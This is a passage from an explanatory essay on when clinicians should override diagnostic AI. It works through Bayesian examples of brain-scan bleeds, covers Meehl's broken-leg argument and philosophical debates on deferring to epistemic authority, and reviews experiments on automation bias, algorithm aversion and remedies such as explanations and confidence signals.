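The 69% is also an average over two very different kinds of disagreement. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show a bleed. The software flags 90% of the bleeds and clears 90% of the normal scans, while the radiologist gets 80% of each right. The software's errors are independent of the radiologist's.

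| Software | Radiologist | Scans | Scans with a bleed | Chance of a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | 90 | 72 | 80% |
| Flags | Clears | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| Clears | Flags | 170 | 8 | 5% |
| Clears | Clears | 650 | 2 | 0.3% |

The software is right in 180 of the 260 disagreements, which is 69% again. But when it flags a scan that the radiologist would clear, it is right only 20% of the time, because bleeds are uncommon and even a good test produces many false alarms among 900 normal scans. When it clears a scan that she would flag, it is right 95% of the time. A radiologist who dismisses a flag is therefore usually correct in this example, even though the software is better than she is. Whether she was probably wrong in a disagreement depends on which of them flagged the scan, as well as on which is more accurate overall.

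### Adding a fact the AI did not have

Some systems report a probability as well as a label. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the event occurs, so that of all the scans given an 8% chance of a bleed, 8% contain one. A radiologist can start from a calibrated figure and adjust it for information the software never received.

The adjustment is easiest to calculate in odds. An 8% probability of a bleed means odds of 8 to 92, or 2 to 23. Suppose a nurse mentions that the patient takes a blood thinner, and the software analyzed only the image. The radiologist needs the likelihood ratio, which is the share of patients with a bleed who take blood thinners divided by the share of patients without a bleed who take them. If the ratio is 5, she multiplies the odds by 5 and gets 10 to 23, which is a probability of 30% (10 / 33).

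A fact can also lower the probability. If an older scan shows the same bright spot, and such a match is a fifth as common among patients with a new bleed as among those without one, the odds of a bleed fall from 2:23 to 2:115, or a 1.7% chance.

How much a new fact should change her estimate also depends on the probability the software gave. If the software had put the chance of a bleed at 0.1%, learning about the blood thinner would raise it only to 0.5%.

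If the software had the medication list, the 8% already accounts for the blood thinner, and multiplying by 5 would count that evidence twice and exaggerate the danger. The likelihood ratio should also come from patients whose scans look like this one rather than from patients in general, because a fact that is informative in general may add little once the image is known. Doctors will seldom have that ratio and will have to estimate it, so the method is better for judging whether a fact could plausibly change the decision than for calculating an exact probability.

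The radiologist's own reading can enter the calculation in the same way. If she clears 20% of scans with a bleed and 80% of scans without one, her "clear" has a likelihood ratio of one quarter. This lowers the software's 8% to about 2%, provided her errors are independent of the software's.

### Broken legs

The best-known example of such a fact comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared clinicians' judgment with simple statistical rules. In his example, a table of past behavior shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should disregard the 90% and predict that he will stay home.

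Meehl nevertheless thought that the rules were usually more accurate, and later reviews support this. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes two. Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 predictions and found that the mechanical method was more accurate by about five percentage points or more in 46%, the two were close in 48%, and clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%. In a later review of 48 predictions, statistics did better in 52% and clinicians in 10%. The rules were often crude. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors, such as whether they had ever held a job, and added up the points. Of the men he expected to violate parole, 51% did. The figure was the same for one prison psychiatrist's predictions and 30% for another's.

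Recht argues that this result is close to inevitable once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score. Suppose 100 patients look identical in the available data, and 8 of them have a bleed. A forecaster who sees only those data can't tell the patients apart, so she should give each the same probability, p. The Brier score, a common penalty, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a bleed, 0 for none). The average penalty is 0.08 × (1 − p)² + 0.92 × p², which is smallest when p is 0.08. As long as the future resembles the past, the best forecast is therefore the group's past rate, and an expert using the same data can do no better than match it.

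A broken leg helps because it is new information that distinguishes one person from the rest of the group. The studies are a poor test of how well people use such facts, since Meehl's comparison gives the clinician and the rule the same information. They do suggest that a doctor who overrides an AI using only the information it had needs a better justification than experience.

Meehl also warned that people find exceptions like the broken leg too often. Imagine 1,000 Fridays on which the table predicts a trip to the movies. On ten of them the professor has a broken leg and stays home, and on the others the table is right 90% of the time. A colleague who overrides the table only on those ten days gets ten more predictions right than the table does. If he also overrides it on 40 days when the professor merely looks tired, he reverses 36 correct predictions and fixes 4 by luck, so he ends up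 with 22 fewer correct predictions than the table. He would still do better than the table if he made no more than about twelve of these unwarranted overrides.

A clinician's confidence that a case is an exception doesn't justify overriding the table. "Why should we care whether you think this one is different", Meehl asked, in a passage that Recht quotes. He proposed counting how often the clinician is right when he feels that way, and ignoring him if the table still does better. A hospital could do this by recording the reason for each override and checking it against what happened. Overrides based on an older scan might be right nine times in ten, and those based on a general impression only two in ten.

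Recht opposes giving statistical rules the final say. They become less accurate as the population changes, and some medical risk scores stay in use for decades although they become ineffective within years. He also thinks that averages miss what matters to the person affected, and that doctors and judges often consider benefits that nobody measures. Population change is a good reason to distrust a particular rule. The objection to averages is weaker when the only question is whether a patient has a bleed, because if nothing else is known about her, using the group's rate also gives her the best chance of a correct diagnosis. It is stronger when the decision involves something outside the prediction, such as whether a dying patient wants another scan.

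### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far we have counted every error the same, but a missed bleed can kill someone, while a needless follow-up scan costs some money, takes time and exposes the patient to some radiation. Suppose a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless scan. If the chance of a bleed is p, the expected harm is 50p from sending the patient home and 1 − p from ordering a follow-up. The follow-up is better when 50p is greater than 1 − p, which is when p is above 1/51, or about 2%.

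Now suppose the software labels a scan "clear" while giving it an 8% chance of a bleed. The label is the better guess, since it will be right 92 times in 100. But sending home 100 such patients would miss 8 bleeds, for a total harm of 400, while following up all of them would mean 92 needless scans, for a total harm of 92. A doctor should therefore not rely on the label alone. If she orders the follow-up, she overrides the label but accepts the software's estimate, so the software's better accuracy is no argument against her.

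In the table above, the chance of a bleed exceeds the 2% threshold in every row except the last, so a disagreement in either direction is a reason for a follow-up. The radiologist who dismissed a flag was probably right that there was no bleed, but a 20% chance of one is ten times the threshold. This threshold can justify many scans (350 of the 1,000 in that example), and the result depends on whether a miss really is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary scan. If it is only 10 times as bad, the threshold rises to 9% and the patient with an 8% chance of a bleed goes home. Accuracy figures don't supply this ratio, so someone has to choose it. Courts make a related comparison when they weigh a risk against the burden of avoiding it.

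The developer may already have accounted for the harm of a missed case when setting the software's threshold. If the software flags every scan with a probability above 2%, a doctor who follows up "clear" scans just to be safe may be counting that harm twice. She can tell only if she knows the threshold or sees the probability. Seeing the probability may not be enough, though. Across the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, showing people how confident the AI was made no significant difference to how well they did with it.

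The calculation also fails if the 8% is wrong for this kind of patient. Software can be calibrated across all its patients and still overstate the risk for the young and understate it for the old.

### The reviewer's break-even point

A hospital that asks someone to review every output needs to know whether the reviews remove more errors than they add. Suppose the software makes 50 errors in 10,000 cases. The reviewer catches 80% of them, leaving 10, but she also wrongly overturns 1% of the 9,950 correct outputs, which adds about 100. Her reviews therefore raise the total from 50 errors to about 110.

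To break even, she must wrongly overturn no more than 40 of the 9,950 correct outputs, which is a false override rate of about 0.4%. In general, the rate has to stay below

catch rate × AI error rate / (1 − AI error rate).

The limit falls quickly as the AI improves. If the software were wrong in 10% of cases, a reviewer with the same catch rate could wrongly overturn almost 9% of its correct outputs and still break even. If it made only 5 errors in 10,000 cases, her limit would be 0.04%, or one correct output in 2,500. A reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore go from reducing the total number of errors to increasing it as the software improves.

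In other words, more than half of her overrides must be right. In the example, she made about 140 overrides and only 40 were right. In one of the two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, on fake hotel reviews, people using the AI scored four points lower than the AI alone, so their wrong overrides outnumbered their right ones by four in every hundred reviews. In the other, on bird photographs, people using the AI scored 17 points higher than the AI alone, so their right overrides outnumbered their wrong ones by 17 in every hundred photographs.

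The result also depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose all 50 errors are missed bleeds, each as harmful as 50 needless follow-ups, and every false override is one needless follow-up. By catching 40 of the bleeds, the reviewer prevents harm equal to 2,000 follow-ups while causing about 100. She could wrongly overturn 20% of the correct outputs before doing more harm than good. But if her overrides dismiss flags, each correct one saves a single follow-up and each mistake misses a bleed, so at least 98% of them have to be right. This suggests different rules for adding and cancelling follow-ups. A hospital can let a radiologist add one on modest grounds but require much stronger grounds to cancel one.

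The break-even rate is a long-run average over ordinary errors, so it leaves out any value a veto has in preventing a rare disaster. It also doesn't show that a particular override was unreasonable, since a reviewer with a bad record may have had an excellent reason this time.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

The arithmetic adds the AI's output to whatever else the person knows. Some philosophers think this is the wrong way to treat a better judge. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) defends preemption, the older view behind AI preemptionism. On this view, an authority's belief "replaces my other reasons" for or against it. I should let it do so when I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out myself. Zagzebski thinks even a GPS system can be an authority, though it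 lacks the trust between people that makes human authority stronger. On the rival total evidence view, people should weigh the authority's belief together with their own reasons.

The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz and rests on the authority's better track record. With the accuracies given at the start (90% for the AI and 80% for the person, with independent errors), a person who always follows the AI is right 90% of the time. If she follows it in only a random half of their disagreements, she is right 85% of the time. Giving her own view some weight seems only to make her less accurate.

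The argument works if she can't tell good overrides from bad ones. But if she overrides the AI in 5 of every 26 disagreements and is right in 3 of those 5, her accuracy rises to 91%, higher than the AI's. The dispute is largely about whether someone who is less accurate overall could ever choose her overrides that well.

Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, argues that a layperson could reasonably override an authority, because authorities are not omniscient and she may have good reasons that the authority lacks. He repeats the philosopher Bocheński's story about training as a pilot. After careful calculation, Bocheński planned to cross a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński followed him. Jäger thinks the story suggests that the instructor didn't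 know Bocheński's reasons, and that they were good ones. The story then shows that an authority can overlook something, but not that Bocheński should have flown his own route, since he had no idea what the instructor knew about it.

Constantin and Grundmann, who defend preemption, reply that the authority's domain is narrower than it looks. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight and I look up at a clear sky and see nothing, my method is as good as hers, so she is no longer my authority on that question. Jäger finds this odd, because it implies that she would also lose her authority over me if I looked up and saw the comet. The reply protects preemption from the counterexample, but the radiologist would then have to work out whether her evidence is good enough to take the question out of the software's domain before she could know whether to ignore that evidence.

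Arnon Keren, who accepts preemption but not Raz's argument for it, points out that a believer has a third option: she can suspend judgment in some disagreements and so avoid some false beliefs. Zagzebski answers that the authority can suspend judgment too, so it is still best to believe when the authority believes and suspend judgment when it does. She concedes that people who care more about avoiding falsehood than about believing truths may reasonably suspend judgment more often. In the clinic, ordering a follow-up scan is much like suspending judgment, and the 50-to-1 ratio is a reason to do it often, however good the software is.

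The total evidence view is strongest when the two parties agree. According to Jäger, Katherine Dormandy argues that an authority's belief together with an independent reason of one's own supports a conclusion better than the authority's belief alone. Defenders of preemption object that the authority has usually considered that reason already, so the believer would be counting it twice. Which side is right depends on how much the person's errors overlap with the AI's. A person who lets the AI's answer replace her own reasons remains 90% sure when they agree. If their errors are independent, she should be 97% sure, so preemption discards useful evidence. With the larger overlap, she should be 91% sure, so preemption discards very little. How far to preempt is therefore partly an empirical question.

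It also matters how much more accurate the system is. Jäger says that we wouldn't normally call someone an authority for being right 80% of the time when we are right 78% of the time. The software may therefore not be an authority for a radiologist who is nearly as accurate, even if it is much more accurate than her average colleague.

Preemption also allows some exceptions. Writing about the Catholic Church, Zagzebski accepts that a believer may conclude that the Church is no more likely than she is to be right on a particular matter. If she concludes this very often, though, she will have less reason to think the Church the better judge in general. Similarly, if a radiologist overrides the software every day while agreeing that it reads scans better than she does, either she sees an unusual number of broken-leg cases, where she has decisive information the software lacks, or she doesn't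 really believe it is better.

#### Lange's version for AI

Lange argues that the objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI. Users of a system with an excellent record tend to assume that it has already considered whatever they know, so they drop good reasons that they would have raised with a human expert. He thinks few current systems qualify as authorities, though narrow, well-validated medical imaging tools come close.

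He calls his position a total evidence view, but his rule is closer to preemption than the name suggests. If none of the four conditions holds, the user defers and gives her own reading of the scan no weight. If she has a reason the AI plausibly did not consider, she withholds or reconsiders her deference, but the rule doesn't specify how strong that reason must be. The likelihood ratio can be used to determine this.

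Rejecting preemption also leaves open whether we have positive duties toward those who know more, a question *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) raises. The radiologist seems to have at least a duty to look again.

#### The brain scan under each view

In the Penn State case, the software flagged a bleed and the radiologist saw none. Suppose only one flag in ten is correct, and a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless follow-up.

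Preemption gives two answers, depending on what counts as the software's view. If it is the label, she must believe there is a bleed every time the software flags one, and she will be wrong nine times in ten. If it is the probability, she believes there is a 10% chance of a bleed, sets her own reading aside and orders a follow-up, because 10% is well above 2%. That would have saved the patient, but she would also have to order a follow-up after every flag, however carefully she had looked.

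On the total evidence view, her careful second look counts as evidence. If she finds 95% of bleeds and correctly clears 95% of normal scans, her "clear" lowers the chance of a bleed from 10% to 0.6%, and she can reasonably sign off. If both figures are 80%, the chance falls only to 2.7%, and she should order the follow-up. The more accurate radiologist would have missed this bleed, but her decision would have been sound given what she knew.

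But her overall accuracy may be the wrong figure to use. The bleeds that the software flags and she misses are likely to be faint. If she finds only half of those, the chance of a bleed is still at least 5.5% after she calls the scan clear, and even the better radiologist should order another scan. An argument about whether she was reasonable could depend on the share of faint bleeds she finds, which hardly any hospital has measured.

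Under Lange's rule she defers, because none of his conditions applies. If she has an older scan with the same bright spot, the fourth condition applies and she may decline to defer. She should do so only if the older scan is strong enough evidence against a new bleed. Leaving her own reading aside, the chance of a bleed has to fall from 10% to below 2%, so such a match would have to be about six times as common in patients without a new bleed as in patients with one. Lange also suggests giving the AI the missing fact and asking it again. That is easy with a language model that can read the record, but if the software accepts only a single scan, she has to weigh the older one herself.

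## Measuring how people respond to right and wrong AI advice

The calculations so far assume that the radiologist gives the software's output the weight it deserves. In experiments, people often give an AI's advice too much or too little weight, and the same person can do both within a few hours.

### How researchers measure automation bias

To measure automation bias, researchers have to know when the AI is wrong, so they usually give people cases with known answers and plant errors in the AI's output on some of them. They then count how often people follow the wrong advice (errors of commission) or miss a problem that the AI did not flag (errors of omission).

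The method comes from aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) compared people on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who flew without it did better. *Automation*, a report from the same line of research, adds that people with the computer missed events when it failed but did modestly better on all other events.

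Counting the errors people make after wrong AI advice doesn't show how many the advice caused, because people also make mistakes without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant displayed likely diagnoses in some consultations and ran unseen in the rest. When its main suggestions were wrong, doctors gave a matching wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestions and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. The matches in the unseen consultations presumably occurred because the same misleading symptoms led both doctor and software to the same mistake. Only the 17-point difference could be automation bias, and it was not statistically significant.

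Other experiments compare people's decisions after wrong advice with their decisions after right advice. The difference includes both the harm from wrong advice and the lost benefit of right advice, so it tends to overstate the harm. Researchers can still measure the influence of advice when nobody knows the right answer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, tests only whether a different score changes the decision about the same applicant.

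### Following wrong advice

In the best-known medical experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right grade. Its group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

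| Experience | Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody graded these mammograms without AI suggestions, so the right suggestions may account for part of each gap. But even if the inexperienced radiologists would have graded only half of the 12 correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points.

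All three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions by being better at recognizing them, not by distrusting everything. There were only five radiologists in that group, though. A 2026 scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, also found that experts and people with more self-confidence were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

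Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, did include an unaided baseline. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. One biased model predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The loss from biased models was about four times the gain from the ordinary one. At those rates, clinicians who saw a mixture of the two would be less accurate than with no AI if more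 than about a fifth of the outputs were biased.

These clinicians saw the AI's answer whether or not they wanted it, but consulting it was voluntary in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues. Forty-four physicians worked through six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them got unaltered recommendations and scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. The other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors didn't affect scores on the three cases with unaltered recommendations, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

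### Missing what the machine misses

Errors of omission are harder to study because the AI flags nothing, so there is no bad advice to follow. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the British breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with commercial AI software while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers had selected the cases to include many of the software's genuine errors, with 14 cancers it missed and 14 healthy women it flagged.

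On the cancers that the software missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Their eyes also settled on fewer points per second, 0.44 instead of 0.47. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the study's lead author attributes the undetected cancers to reduced search. But this 6% drop seems too small to explain the loss of almost half the detections. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it.

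The same readers did better when the software raised a false alarm, correctly clearing 39% of the healthy women it flagged, up from 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the software. When the software showed three prompts on it, only two readers did. The prompts had low suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured them.

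The order of the readings may explain part of this change. Everyone read without AI first, and if the readers had become more reluctant to recall women by the second round, they would have found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women even without the AI. Having half of them start with the AI would have shown how much of the change the AI caused.

### Which errors people catch

In the largest of these experiments, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The workers caught 82% of spelling errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. A reviewer's overall catch rate therefore means little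 unless the mix of errors is also known.

Some workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggested one. They rejected fewer suggestions, so they accepted more wrong ones but also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. Whether the first three suggestions were all wrong or all right made no difference to how they treated the rest.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Workers who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, because they missed fewer errors, although they also overturned more correct figures. Scepticism helps when the AI is usually wrong, and four of the seven figures that counted toward the results were wrong. The finding therefore doesn't show that hospitals should hire sceptics. A reviewer who corrected three of the four wrong figures and overturned all three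 correct ones would still finish with four errors, the same number she started with. If the AI were wrong once in 200 cases, the sceptics' extra false overrides might easily outnumber the extra errors they caught.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs. AI suggestions strongly influenced the doses they chose, regardless of their experience or their attitude toward AI.

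### Rejecting right advice

Researchers measure the opposite error, algorithm aversion, by offering people accurate advice and counting how often they reject it, or by giving two groups identical advice and telling one group it came from a person and the other it came from a machine. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarizes experiments in which people preferred their own or another person's opinion although they knew the algorithm was more accurate and the choice cost them money. Aversion is often stronger among experts in the subject. In other experiments, people without special expertise showed algorithm appreciation, giving a machine's advice more weight than the same advice from a person.

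People become more averse to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In the early work that the admissions study reviews, they then discounted its forecasts even though it still outperformed the human alternative. A radiologist who remembers the software flagging a smudge on the lens may trust its later flags less.

*How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids* lists several further reasons for doctors to refuse help. They may believe that their error rate is too low to justify using an aid, or fail to recognize that a routine-looking case is hard. They may also fear that patients and colleagues will think less of them. Early research supported this fear, but more recent research does not.

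The direct evidence that radiologists are averse to AI is weaker than the general literature suggests. In *Do as AI say* (2021), physicians received chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it had the AI label, but physicians with less expertise in X-rays did not. A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, did not confirm the radiologists' dislike, though it recruited 106 of them instead of the planned 128 and could have missed a small effect. Medical Economics reports the JAMA essay's claim that three-quarters of studies find algorithm aversion. That figure counts the studies that detected aversion and doesn't measure how often an expert turns down a correct answer.

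Some of what looks like aversion is good judgment. The admissions study cites a randomised trial at Georgia State University in which student advisers worked with an algorithm. Researchers in the trial estimated that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context the algorithm lacked. Scoring every departure from the algorithm as aversion would have counted these broken-leg cases against the advisers.

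### How one person can do both

In *Do as AI say*, the radiologists thought less of advice with an AI label, yet wrong advice lowered the physicians' accuracy whatever its supposed source. People's opinion of an adviser is evidently different from how much its advice influences them. A radiologist who has read "pneumonia" interprets the X-ray with pneumonia in mind, even if she has a low opinion of whoever suggested it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. People are also poor judges of how much advice influences them. The intensive care doctors' reports of how useful they found the AI's explanations were unrelated to whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions.

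The two errors also arise in different situations. The radiologist can reject a flag out of aversion only when it conflicts with a view she already holds. She can miss a bleed through omission when the software flags nothing and she has not yet searched the scan. The mammography readers handled the software's false alarms well but its missed findings badly, as Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist, noted in an editorial on the study. Part of that pattern is sensible. In the earlier worked example, only 20% of the flags that the radiologist disputed were correct, while almost every scan that both she and the software cleared was normal. But she can take a reasonable distrust of flags and trust in unflagged scans too far, and so both dismiss a true flag and miss an unflagged bleed on the same day.

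How often someone overrides an AI is a poor measure of how well they judge when to override it. Suppose the software is wrong on 10 scans in 100 and a radiologist overrides it on exactly 10. If the software was wrong on only two of those, she has left eight of its errors in place and added eight of her own. To see the problem, a hospital would need to know what share of the software's errors she catches and how often she overrides it when it is right.

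### Remedies

#### Explanations

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether showing an AI's reasons helps users notice when those reasons are bad. They gave half of their clinicians heatmaps that marked the parts of the X-ray behind the model's prediction. The biased models' heatmaps sometimes highlighted the patient's bones instead of the lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 points with heatmaps and 11.3 points without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

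Explanations added little in two other experiments. The intensive care doctors did not follow the AI more when it listed the factors behind its suggested dose. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The heatmap's added benefit was not statistically significant.

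The literature review in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with working out the answer alone. A radiologist can check a suspected bleed in seconds if an arrow points to it, but not if a heatmap colours half the brain. The radiologist Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, warns that heatmaps show which areas the software relied on, but not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

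#### Training

Training seems to work better at stopping people from following bad advice than at helping them notice problems the machine fails to flag. In an experiment with two-person crews and people working alone, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. Warning people to question the machine's advice does not help much when it gives no advice. Crews made both kinds of error as often as individuals.

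The 44 physicians in Pakistan had all taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically, but the planted errors still misled them. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

#### Deciding before seeing the advice

A hospital can also require the radiologist to commit to a reading before she sees the software's answer. *Trusting the Tool* counts this among the "cognitive forcing functions" that have reduced over-reliance in experiments, and Pesapane calls it the "cheapest available protection" against anchoring. It also helps keep her errors independent of the software's, and that independence made their agreement such strong evidence in the earlier arithmetic.

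The size of the benefit in medicine is less clear. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Doctors diagnosed better under both arrangements than with conventional resources, but neither arrangement reliably beat the AI alone. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may also have a drawback, though these studies don't settle whether it does. Someone who has written down "no bleed" has a position to defend, which could make them more averse to the AI's advice.

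#### Confidence signals

The most encouraging result comes from a sequel to the Pakistani trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Seventy-two physicians with AI training received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9.

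This was a larger benefit than any of the explanations produced. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. The traffic light probably worked better because it used three more opinions rather than ChatGPT's own confidence, and a warning from independent judges is more useful than an adviser's estimate of its own reliability.

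The design also favored the signal. The researchers had inserted the errors by hand, so the other three models had no reason to share them. When a model makes an error on its own, because a case is misleading or the medical literature is mistaken, models trained on similar text may well make the same error, and the light would then be green. The trial can't show how often that would happen. It also can't show whether the benchmark figure helped, because it tested the figure and the light together.

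#### Pay and accountability

Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a 75-pence bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth. The bonus had no meaningful effect, perhaps because it was so small or because money can't make people see an error they don't understand.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. The pilots also tended to remember seeing instrument readings that had never appeared, because those were the readings one would expect. A professional who later tells a court what she checked may therefore sincerely misremember it.

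### How far the experiments carry over

Real AI systems are wrong much less often than the ones in these experiments. The AI was wrong on 30% of the test mammograms in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, and on half of the cases in one arm of the first Pakistani trial. In the eye-tracking study, two-thirds of the mammograms showed cancer, and the software had missed 35% of the cancers. These high error rates could distort the results in either direction. People who meet frequent errors may become suspicious, so clinicians who see one error a month may be less alert than the participants were. But rare errors also do less total damage, however badly people handle each one. The participants also knew that no patient depended on them, and most of the medical studies were small. Sánchez (2026) reviews this literature in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concludes that it does not establish how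 large or lasting the harm is.

The best field evidence supports the opposite conclusion. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that assigned 105,934 women to have their screening mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard two readers. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with 44% less reading work. The trial also counted cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, where omission errors should appear. These occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so using AI did not lead radiologists to miss more cancers overall.

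The two results can be reconciled. About 8 women per 1,000 in the AI group had a cancer, including those that surfaced later. If the software missed one cancer in ten, and the radiologists' detection of those fell by 32 percentage points, as in the eye-tracking study, they would miss about one additional cancer for every 4,000 women screened. The AI's net gain in MASAI was more than five cancers for every 4,000. So even if automation bias makes radiologists much worse at detecting the cancers the software misses, the loss can be much smaller than the gain from using the software.

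Smaller studies of mammography also found benefits. RSNA (2025) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which AI made radiologists more accurate and drew more of their attention to suspicious areas. Pesapane points to another study, published a week after the one by Taib and colleagues, in which AI brought general radiologists closer to the detection rate of breast specialists.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in two Chinese hospitals. A chatbot interviewed patients and sent a report with preliminary diagnoses to the specialist they were about to see. The researchers then checked whether specialists had copied the AI. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish notes written after reading a report from notes written without one, and the specialists' diagnoses,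 tests and treatments did not differ significantly. The researchers take this as strong evidence against copying. It is weaker evidence against automation bias, because the test did not isolate the cases in which the chatbot was wrong, and specialists spent an average of only 15 seconds on each report, too little time to come to over-rely on it.

The evidence from the Kenyan clinics is more worrying. In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) summarize a review of 1,469 visits there, in which reviewers judged the AI's recommendation actively harmful in 115 (7.8%). Of those 115 recommendations, 67 reached the clinician's final notes, so clinicians kept out about four in ten. Clinicians might have written some of the 67 without the AI, and the reviewers also found 118 visits in which an existing risk disappeared completely. The later randomised trial found no significant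 difference in treatment failure.

### Telling justified reliance from bias

Suppose the software is right about 95 scans in 100 and the radiologist about 85, and she can't tell which of its answers are wrong. If she always follows it, she will make five errors instead of the 15 she would have made on her own. But an experimenter who looked only at those five scans would find that she accepted wrong advice every time. So we can't infer bias just because someone accepted wrong advice, or aversion just because they rejected a correct flag.

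The radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues had seen the supposed AI get ten out of ten cases right before it made a mistake, so some trust was reasonable. But they also had the mammogram itself as evidence. Whether they relied on the AI too much depends on what a careful look at the image would have told them, so it is useful to know how radiologists read the same images unaided. If most radiologists misread a scan unaided, one who misread it with the AI's advice was probably not biased by the AI.

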